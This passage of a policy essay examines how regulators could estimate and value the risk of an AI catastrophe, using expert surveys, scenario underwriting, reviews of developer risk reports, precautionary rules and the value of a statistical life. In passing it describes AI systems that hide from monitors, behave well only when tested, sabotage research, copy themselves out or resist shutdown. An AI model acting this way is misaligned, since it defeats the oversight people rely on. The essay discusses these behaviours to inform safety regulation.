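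### The claim that every choice implies a probability

Phillips-Robins calls deep uncertainty an incoherent concept in practical policymaking. The argument starts from the economist Milton Friedman's claim that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. New Yorkers may say that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still take the train to work, so they must think the chance is tiny.

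A Dutch book argument is meant to show that refusing to assign probabilities is irrational. Suppose an official offers to sell a $10 ticket that pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and an $80 ticket that pays $100 if it does not. A trader who buys both pays $90 and is sure to collect $100. The official can avoid this guaranteed loss only by setting prices that add up to at least $100. If the official is also willing to buy at the same prices, the prices must add up to exactly $100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

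The argument assumes that a rational person will always take one side of a bet. But the official could offer to buy the catastrophe ticket for $1 or sell it for $30, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Nobody can guarantee a profit from those offers, and they fit a range of probabilities better than a single one. (Collecting on a bet about human extinction would also be difficult, so such bets are a poor guide to what people believe.)

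Phillips-Robins replies that a policymaker cannot walk away as a gambler can, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, but an observer can learn much less about an agency's estimate of a risk from its choice than from a stated probability. Suppose an agency rejects a testing requirement that would cost $100 million a year and halve the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If it weighed only expected costs and benefits, it must have thought the chance was below 1 in 5,000, but its estimate could have been 1 in 6,000 or 1 in 6 billion. If it rejected the rule because it lacked staff or feared a lawsuit, an observer cannot infer anything about its estimate from the decision.

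People sometimes make choices that do not fit any single probability. Farber describes a classic experiment with two urns, one holding half red balls and half blue, the other holding both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix, whether they are betting on red or blue. To fit Friedman's account, they would have to believe that the other urn is less than half red and also less than half blue.

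This may be a mistake in a laboratory, where the subjects know exactly what could be in the urn, but Farber thinks it is often reasonable elsewhere. If two models of a situation give completely different answers, we probably do not understand the situation, and both models could be wrong in ways nobody has considered.

#### Whether an implied probability is evidence

A Dutch book argument requires only that an official's probabilities be consistent with each other. An official who prices the two tickets at $1 and $99 is as safe from a guaranteed loss as one who prices them at $50 each, though the second thinks a catastrophe is fifty times as likely as the first does. An agency also cannot cite the probability implied by its decision as a reason for that decision, because that would be circular.

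The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule similarly object that forcing people to state probabilities produces numbers without "any credible epistemic warrant". They conclude that planning for the worst case and planning for the best case are equally rational. Phillips-Robins answers that biases also distort intuition and rules of thumb, so the remedy is to make better estimates, which officials can do by working systematically and revising their estimates as they learn more.

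That answer works well for weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of human extinction that way. People can check forecasts of earlier steps, such as how soon AI systems acquire a dangerous ability, but skill at predicting those may not carry over to predicting extinction.

Phillips-Robins is therefore right that agencies cannot avoid making a judgement, and writing it down has some value. If one office spends $500 million protecting the power grid from rogue AI while another treats the danger as negligible, written estimates would expose the contradiction. But an implied probability should not go into a benefit-cost analysis as if it were a finding.

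### Estimates an agency could cite

The 2003 Circular recommends asking experts for estimates when data are missing. Several groups have already asked experts about AI catastrophe.

The largest sample comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked different groups different versions of a question about extinction, three in all.

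The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). It later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. After weeks of discussion, the two groups still disagreed widely.

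| Who answered | What they were estimating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (about 1,300) | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (about 660) | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (about 660) | AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
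| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The same | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| 11 people worried about AI | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| 11 sceptics | The same | 0.12% |

The answers vary widely even within a group. Among the AI researchers, the mean was between 14% and 19%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

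The wording of the question also matters. Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the researchers' median for loss of control was 10%, twice their median for AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, and many probably chose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a small difference between the groups could have moved the median from 5% to 10%. An agency that cited only the 10% figure would be relying on a number that may be higher just because of who was asked and how they rounded.

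The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed the public. The median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2% when asked for a percentage. When the Institute instead showed people the odds of other rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer as "1 in X", the median fell to about 1 in 30 million. Experts may be less easily swayed, but few have practice telling a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

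It is also unclear who counts as an expert. People who build AI systems know how the systems work, but most have never studied disasters or international conflict. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. This argument is central to many predictions of loss of control.

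The forecasters' past accuracy has not settled whose estimates of long-term risk to believe. In 2025 the Institute scored the tournament's short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Accuracy on the short-term questions had little connection with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the superforecasters' larger error on the Olympiad does not show that they also underestimated the risk of extinction.

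An agency that relies on summaries of these surveys can easily get the findings wrong. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, report that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that "these respondents" put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher. Their footnote cites two surveys, so the two figures probably describe different people.

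#### From a survey answer to a benefit

None of these figures is quite what an agency needs. A disaster that killed 50 million people would meet Phillips-Robins's definition of a catastrophe, but the tournament's questions cover only disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The researchers' survey includes permanent disempowerment, which might kill nobody.

The agency also needs an annual figure. If the risk were constant, the tournament experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 1 in 2,600 a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would be about 1 in 20,000. But AI risk is unlikely to be constant, and a rule might be in force only during the safest or most dangerous part of the century.

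Above all, the agency needs to know how much its rule would change the risk. A 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risk came closer to estimating this. Its median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell to 0.4% if governments and developers also adopted a package of safeguards, including screening orders for synthetic DNA. An agency could use the 1.1-percentage-point difference as a first estimate of how much the package would reduce the annual risk. However, the study concerned misuse, and the experts could not have given such specific answers about a system escaping human control.

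If a rule would remove the same share of the risk whichever group is right, its estimated benefit is proportional to the estimate of total risk. So if the sceptics' 0.12% implies an expected benefit of $10 million a year, the worried group's 20% implies about $1.7 billion. An agency should show both results, because an average would hide that the decision depends on which group is right.

### Why AI has no failure record

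Airlines have recorded engine failures over hundreds of millions of flights, so aviation regulators do not have to survey engineers to estimate the failure rate. Reactor meltdowns are much rarer, but engineers can estimate their probability by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, all of which have failed many times.

This method is harder to use for AI because the failures may not be independent. Unlike a failing pump, an AI system trying to avoid detection might wait until several safeguards were weak at once, so multiplying their separate failure rates could make a disaster look much less likely than it is.

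Analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong with AI, whereas regulators in many other fields at least know what they are looking for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, laboratories can test for it, and clinical trials can show how often it happens. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the definitions, tests and reporting systems that make this possible. The paper also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

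A short period without disaster is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a system has run *n* times without failing. The highest failure rate *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of that record satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. After a million safe flights, *p* is about 3 in a million. After ten years without an AI catastrophe, *p* is about 26% a year. The true risk is probably much lower, but ten years without a catastrophe is not enough to establish that. The calculation also treats each year as an independent trial with the same risk, although developers replace their models every few months.

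Casper and colleagues make a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger. Nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth, which killed the crew. By the same formula, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch.

Casper and colleagues conclude that a high standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect unprecedented harms. They add that companies control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence.

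Others fear that governments will regulate imaginary dangers. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, thinks governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computers. This is a better argument against a ban than against a reporting requirement. Many supporters of evidence-based AI policy object mainly to policies that commit the government heavily and are hard to reverse. A cheap rule requiring developers to report incidents would help supply the evidence these supporters want.

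### Asking underwriters to price imagined disasters

Carpenter and colleagues propose to fill the gap by having one group imagine detailed disasters and another estimate their probability and cost. They base this on a federal exercise in which terrorism insurers must estimate their losses from an attack that has never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday.

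For AI, the procedure would have six steps:

1. An agency, company or non-profit writes a detailed account of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have actually happened.
4. The organiser combines the estimates into a revised figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the account and the figures.
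6. It writes a new scenario and repeats the process.

In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces five vials in a borrowed laboratory and spreads traces through twenty New York subway cars during the morning rush. About 5,000 people travel in those cars before the system shuts down. An underwriter can question each step, such as whether anyone at the laboratory would notice, and a regulator can look for the step easiest to block.

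The expected annual loss from a scenario is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average cost. If underwriters expect an attack once in 500 years and put the damage at $50 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues suppose that an analyst who does not speculate systematically would still notice some fraction of the imagined risks. If that fraction were 30%, the analyst would miss $70 million of that expected annual loss.

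This result is weaker than it looks because it measures the ordinary analyst's error against the speculators' own estimate, which may also be wrong. When Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes by the underwriters, they assume these average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate unfamiliar dangers, more rounds of speculation will not correct that bias.

Each detail added to a story makes the event less likely, since more things have to happen, but often makes it seem more believable. An agency can also count part of the risk twice if its stories overlap, as it would by adding the risk of an attack on Brooklyn's subway to the risk of an attack on New York's subway. Carpenter and colleagues do recommend keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, which should help keep a story's vividness from affecting how the underwriters price it.

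An agency could try the procedure under the 2003 Circular, which already allows scenarios. The procedure would probably be most useful for finding dangers that nobody had listed, since the probabilities would still be expert opinion.

### How far to trust a developer's own estimate

AI developers know more about their models than any agency does, because they run the tests and hold the records. They also lose money if a model seems too dangerous to release.

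Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that the company's models could act against its intentions in high-stakes settings. It breaks the question into separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had gone unnoticed. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

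Breaking up the question makes the reasoning easier to check, but errors can multiply. If the company estimates a 1% chance of hidden misalignment and a 30% chance that safeguards would fail against it, the chance of both is 0.3%. If the true figures are each twice as high, the chance of both is 1.2%, four times the estimate. Some mistakes would affect several claims at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that behaved well only during tests could make both misalignment and hidden capabilities look less likely.

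METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

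The reason they agree matters to a regulator. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the estimate goes out of date when the company trains a more capable one. A federal rule may take two years to write and stay in force for twenty, so the July 2026 rating is weak evidence about the models the rule would eventually cover.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

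METR had reached similarly mixed verdicts earlier in the year. In a review of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident, but found several of the report's supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) agreed, partly on the basis of its own tests, that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report's evidence was not enough to show this.

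In November METR published two more documents, after getting much more access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI-driven research was low for the models of mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. That may be a good reason, but an agency that asks the public to comment on a rule would struggle to defend the rule with evidence the public cannot see.

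In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the difficulty goes beyond one company. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report good results on alignment tests, but they may have trained their models to do well on the tests without making them safer. Cotra says the companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and wants outside investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible.

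An agency could cite Anthropic's rating, together with METR's reviews, as evidence that a catastrophe from the company's mid-2026 models was unlikely. It should not treat that "low" rating as a probability for AI as a whole, because the rating covers only one company and other developers may be less careful.

### Precaution and the worst case

If no estimate is good enough to use, an agency might choose a method that does not need one. The best known such method is the precautionary principle, which Phillips-Robins rejected. Druzin and colleagues apply it to AI, arguing that international law, including the right to life, obliges states to act against the risk of extinction even without full scientific certainty. But an agency with a duty to act would still have to decide whether to require tests, license developers or ban certain models.

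According to Farber, Cass Sunstein has proposed versions of the principle for catastrophes that differ in strictness. Under the mildest, regulators need only take unlikely catastrophes into account. Under a stricter version, they buy a margin of safety, as a homeowner buys fire insurance, and how large a margin they buy depends on its cost. For AI, this might mean paying for stronger isolation of agents during tests. Under the strictest, regulators identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

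That last version resembles maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein has more recently supported maximin for some catastrophic risks, with limits to keep its use sensible.

Phillips-Robins objects that maximin takes caution much too far. Suppose trials show that a heart drug is safe and would save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001% chance that they have missed a serious long-term danger to millions of patients. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug, because the rule doesn't take into account how unlikely the danger is.

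Precaution can also lead to paralysis, because both building AI and banning it could end in disaster. AI might destroy humanity, or it might design cures for the worst diseases. A defender of precaution can answer that extinction is permanent, whereas a delayed cure can still arrive later. This is a good reason to give extinction more weight, but patients would still die during the delay, and the argument does not settle how long a delay is worth accepting.

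Maximin often gives an agency no way to choose between policies. An agency might compare doing nothing, requiring safety tests, and banning the largest training runs in the United States. Extinction remains possible under all three, because a dangerous model could pass the tests or come from another country. The worst outcomes are equally bad, so maximin cannot rank the policies, even if one makes extinction far less likely.

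Limiting precaution to "plausible" catastrophes would avoid some absurd results. But Phillips-Robins points out that setting the cut-off requires a judgement about probability, and an agency that can make this judgement could use it in a benefit-cost analysis instead. This objection goes a little too far, because an agency may know that a danger is too likely to ignore without knowing whether its probability is 0.1% or 10%, just as a doctor may order a scan without knowing how likely a tumour is. Sunstein's milder versions require only this kind of rough judgement, although an agency that adds a margin of safety must still decide how large to make it.

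### Weighing the worst case against the best

One of the methods in Farber's proposed text, α-maxmin, gives some weight to good outcomes as well. The decision maker combines the expected result under the most pessimistic credible model with the expected result under the most optimistic one:

Score = α × (worst expected result) + (1 − α) × (best expected result)

The weight α runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist. It describes the official's attitude to uncertainty, so the official does not have to claim that the worse model has a probability of α.

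Because the method uses expected results, it can rank policies that maximin cannot. If a testing requirement halves the chance of extinction under the pessimistic model, its score improves even though extinction is still possible. The agency does not have to decide which model is right, but it still needs probabilities within each model.

In Farber's example, one model predicts expected harm of $1 billion from a decision and the other predicts $10 billion. He gives no weights. With equal weights, the combined harm is $5.5 billion. With a weight of 0.8 on the worse model, it is (0.8 × $10 billion) + (0.2 × $1 billion) = $8.2 billion. A precaution that cost $6 billion and prevented all the harm would fail at equal weights and pass at 0.8. (Farber would first adjust each model's figure for the decision maker's aversion to risk, which this arithmetic leaves out.)

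Both of Farber's models predict harm, but AI might also bring enormous benefits. The table shows how that possibility changes the score for allowing a new kind of AI system, relative to a score of zero for refusing it. The dollar figures are illustrative.

| Best model | Worst model | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.8 | Refuse if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion harm | $10 billion harm | −$5.5 billion | −$8.2 billion | Refuse at any α |
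| $100 billion gain | $10 billion harm | +$45 billion | +$12 billion | 0.91 |
| $100 billion gain | $10 trillion harm | −$4.95 trillion | −$7.98 trillion | 0.01 |
| $10 trillion gain | $10 trillion harm | $0 | −$6 trillion | 0.5 |

With a possible gain of $100 billion, even a fairly pessimistic official would allow the system. If the worst model predicts $10 trillion of harm instead, almost any official would refuse it. When both extremes are huge, the decision depends entirely on the official's optimism, so two reasonable people could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

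The choice of models can therefore matter more than the choice of α. Farber wants officials to ask which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how optimistic to be when weighing them. These questions are simple enough for politicians and the public to debate. But a company could argue for excluding the $10 trillion loss as science fiction, and its critics could say the same about the $10 trillion gain. The agency would again need a rough idea of how likely each is.

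Less drastic policies are easier to justify. Suppose the gain under the best model and the harm under the worst are each $10 trillion, and a testing requirement would give up 2% of the gain but prevent 10% of the harm. The requirement would cost $200 billion under the best model and save $1 trillion under the worst, so it would improve the score for anyone whose α is above about 0.17, including some officials too optimistic to support a ban.

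Farber discusses other methods that use more information. One adds the expected value of the better understood, middling outcomes to the average, so that the result does not depend only on the extremes. In another, the decision maker weights each model by how likely it is to be correct, then adds a penalty for not knowing which one is. That method works best when analysts know all the possible models, which is far from true of AI.

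### Policies that hold up in many futures

Analysts using RAND's robust decision making, which Farber's text also mentions, accept a policy that works well enough under most sets of assumptions, even if it is not the best under any of them. They run the candidate policies through a computer model of many possible futures, look for the conditions under which the most promising policies fail, redesign the policies for those conditions, and run the model again.

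For a rule on testing AI models, the assumptions might include how fast capabilities improve, how often tests detect a dangerous model, and how much development moves abroad. The runs might show that testing before release works well unless models can recognise when they are being tested. The agency could then add a requirement to monitor models after release and see whether the combination fails less often. It might next find that monitoring does little if a model can copy itself elsewhere within an hour, and require stronger security as well.

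The results still depend on which futures the analysts include. If a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, that does not mean it has a 90% chance of success, because the analysts may have chosen mostly mild futures. The runs also cannot reveal a weakness that would appear only in a future nobody thought to include. Finally, the analysts need a model of how a rule affects a catastrophe, and for AI they would have to invent much of it.

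It can still show an agency what to find out next. If a testing rule's success depends mainly on whether models can recognise tests, researchers can study that ability directly, without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

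## What averting a catastrophe is worth

Once an agency has estimated how much its rule would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, it has to value that reduction. Most of the value would come from deaths averted, which agencies convert into dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL). Economists developed the VSL for hazards such as dangerous jobs and car crashes, and it gives strange results when multiplied by a country's population.

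### From deaths to dollars

Suppose a rule on isolating AI agents during tests would cut by one in a million the annual chance of a disaster that kills 10 million Americans. Expected deaths would then fall by ten a year. The current value of a statistical life in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, so the rule's expected benefit would be $142 million a year. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million and has since risen with prices and real incomes.

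US agencies take such figures mainly from the labour market, where economists measure how much extra pay workers get for slightly more dangerous jobs. European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay for safety. Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists often ask about a change in risk of around 1 in 10,000 a year.

Some economists prefer to value years of life rather than whole lives. A new paper by W. Kip Viscusi puts a year at $600,000 to $800,000 with a 3% interest rate, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (October 2026). If every year counts the same, saving a person with 40 years left is worth about $14 million to $18 million, and saving a person with 12 years left about $6 million to $8 million. The choice matters a lot for a rule on air pollution,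 which mostly kills older people, but less for a disaster that kills people of all ages, because the average victim would have about 40 years left.

Agencies value lives differently, and some have recently changed their practice. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would stop putting a dollar value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, according to Feldscher (2026), *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*. An AI regulator that did the same would report its rule's costs in dollars but the lives saved only in words. In February the Consumer Product Safety Commission dropped the idea of valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure (Federal Register notice, 2026). Children make up roughly a fifth of the US population, so doubling their value would have raised the benefit of averting a nationwide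 disaster by about a fifth.

### When the total exceeds the nation's wealth

At a VSL of $14.2 million, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $4.7 quadrillion. That is around 150 years of US gross domestic product (GDP) and many times the value of everything Americans own. Because nobody could pay that much, the VSL seems unsuited to a disaster on this scale.

The difficulty is smaller than it looks, because a rule's benefit is only a fraction of the $4.7 quadrillion. The VSL applies only to small changes in risk. In standard economic models, the value people put on each unit of risk stays constant until the risk reaches about 1 in 1,000, according to *The Big One* (Parson 2007). Whether the VSL applies therefore depends on how much the rule changes each person's risk. A rule that cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would be worth $142 to each American, or $47 billion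 in all, which people could afford. For a rule that cut the chance by ten percentage points, the same method gives $1.42 million each, about 16 times annual GDP per person, so the result is no longer an estimate of what anyone would pay.

Small sums can also add up to more than people have. If the government ran fifty programmes, each charging every resident $1,420 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, each resident would pay $71,000, most of a year's GDP per person. Each programme might pass its own benefit-cost analysis, but residents who had already paid for forty of them would probably be unwilling to pay $1,420 for the next.

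In other respects the VSL may be too low for a catastrophe. The family of a roofer who dies in a fall can still rely on a working economy, hospitals and a food supply, but the survivors of a disaster that killed a third of the population might have none of these. Shulman and Thornley add that some deaths are worse than others. They think the reasoning that led the EPA and the British Treasury to recommend a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents also applies to death in an engineered pandemic or a nuclear winter.

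### Posner's $600 trillion

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the federal judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. As Parson explains, Posner doubled the world population of 6 billion to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. He was thinking of asteroids and particle accelerators, and set aside hostile superintelligent machines as decades away.

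Posner's $50,000 per life is about a hundredth of the value of a statistical life (VSL) that economists used at the time. He reduced the value this way whenever the chance of death was below one in a million, partly because studies of risky choices do not cover such small risks and partly because people tend to ignore them. Parson finds neither reason persuasive. With a VSL of $5 million, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $5, which a wage study could hardly detect. And people often overestimate small risks that they dread.

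The reduction also gives extinction a lower cost than lesser disasters. Posner valued an asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, five times the cost of extinction. He counted each life at $2 million because the strike's probability was above his cut-off. In a talk that Reason reported, he valued a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, which was $7 million a life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering.

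*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the risk from particle accelerators, argues that a life should not be valued less because its loss is unlikely. It multiplies $5 million per life by 6 billion people to get $30 quadrillion, without counting future lives.

An agency could still cite Posner's $600 trillion as a floor, since valuing American deaths alone at today's VSL gives almost eight times as much. But using such a low figure can make a worthwhile rule fail a cost-benefit test. If a rule costs $1 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of extinction by one in a million, its annual benefit is $600 million by Posner's figure and $4.7 billion at the current VSL.

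### The case from people now alive

Shulman and Thornley make a case for preventing extinction that, unlike many others, doesn't depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their risk estimates for the next 100 years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. Together these give a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

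They propose a package of measures, including vaccine research, better detection of new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value it as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
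2. Across 330 million Americans, that averts about 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million a life, the deaths averted are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit arrives after ten years, its present value at a 7% discount rate is $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of American life saved would go to people already alive, and their share of the benefits, $517 billion, still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley used the lowest VSL in the Transportation Department's range and the higher of OMB's two discount rates. With the current VSL of $14.2 million, the same calculation gives about $1.3 trillion. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk. With that estimate, an $11.8 million VSL and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

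The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they do not derive it from how the measures would work. The bar is also low only if the risk is fairly high. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies their method to forecasts from the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, so if they are right, no AI policy could cut that chance by 0.1 points. The AI experts put it at 1.1%, which is more than high enough to allow such a cut.

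A package can also pass a cost-benefit test when parts of it would fail. Suppose $300 billion of the spending produced the whole reduction in risk and the other $100 billion did nothing. The package would still have benefits of $646 billion and costs of $400 billion. An agency has to compare alternatives, and one is always the package without its weakest part.

Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their method, that spending pays for itself if it has a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe within the decade. If Ord's estimate of AI risk is right, it would need to remove less than a five-hundredth of the decade's risk from AI. If the superforecasters' estimate is right, it would need to remove about a twentieth of all the extinction risk from AI up to 2050, which is a lot to expect from $10 billion of research.

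The cost of Covid-19 provides a second justification for the pandemic measures. The United States lost an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost. No past disaster provides similar support for the AI measures, and an agency should not use the record on pandemics to justify them.

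### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. Jones uses this example to suggest that economists can analyse the risk from AI in the same way, but he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

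In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The danger comes once, after a set number of years, and either kills everyone or passes. The more people spend beforehand, the lower the risk, but each further dollar achieves less:

Remaining risk = *d* × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × (1 − *e*)^*n*]

Here *d* is the risk with no spending, *f* is the share of that risk that spending can remove, *e* is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove, and *n* is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. Jones's baseline sets *d* at 1% and both *f* and *e* at one half, with the danger ten years away. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times annual consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations.

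He concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. The answer changes with the inputs:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to the present population | 29.5% |

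Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges around the baseline. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that he could not give an exact figure, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

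These percentages look much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to confuse a one-time payment with annual spending. It calculates that people would pay up to 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk, then treats the 60% as a share of GDP to spend every year for a decade.

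Ordinary benefit-cost analysis gives a more modest result, which depends on the size of the risk. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 a person. With Jones's baseline inputs, that spending cuts the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, a benefit worth about $3,300 a person, which is less than the cost. If the risk is 5%, the median in one version of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the benefit is almost $17,000, well above the cost. The spending breaks even at a risk of about 2.5%.

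Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model both the existential risk from AI and the growth it could bring. In their model, a government acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid a 1% existential risk. This is a limit on what safety is worth, and it does not show that safety can be bought at that price.

Jones differs from Shulman and Thornley mainly on how much it costs to reduce the risk. They expect $400 billion to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, although their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. In Jones's baseline, an equal cut in AI risk would take about a third of a year's GDP, or $10 trillion. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* also gives a wide range, from $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year for a 0.01% reduction in extinction risk. An agency writing a particular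 rule is better placed than these authors because it can at least estimate the rule's cost, but it still has to say how much the rule would reduce the risk.

### Deaths abroad

An AI system that killed most Americans would probably kill people everywhere. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an analysis that counts only American deaths would leave out about 24 of every 25 deaths.

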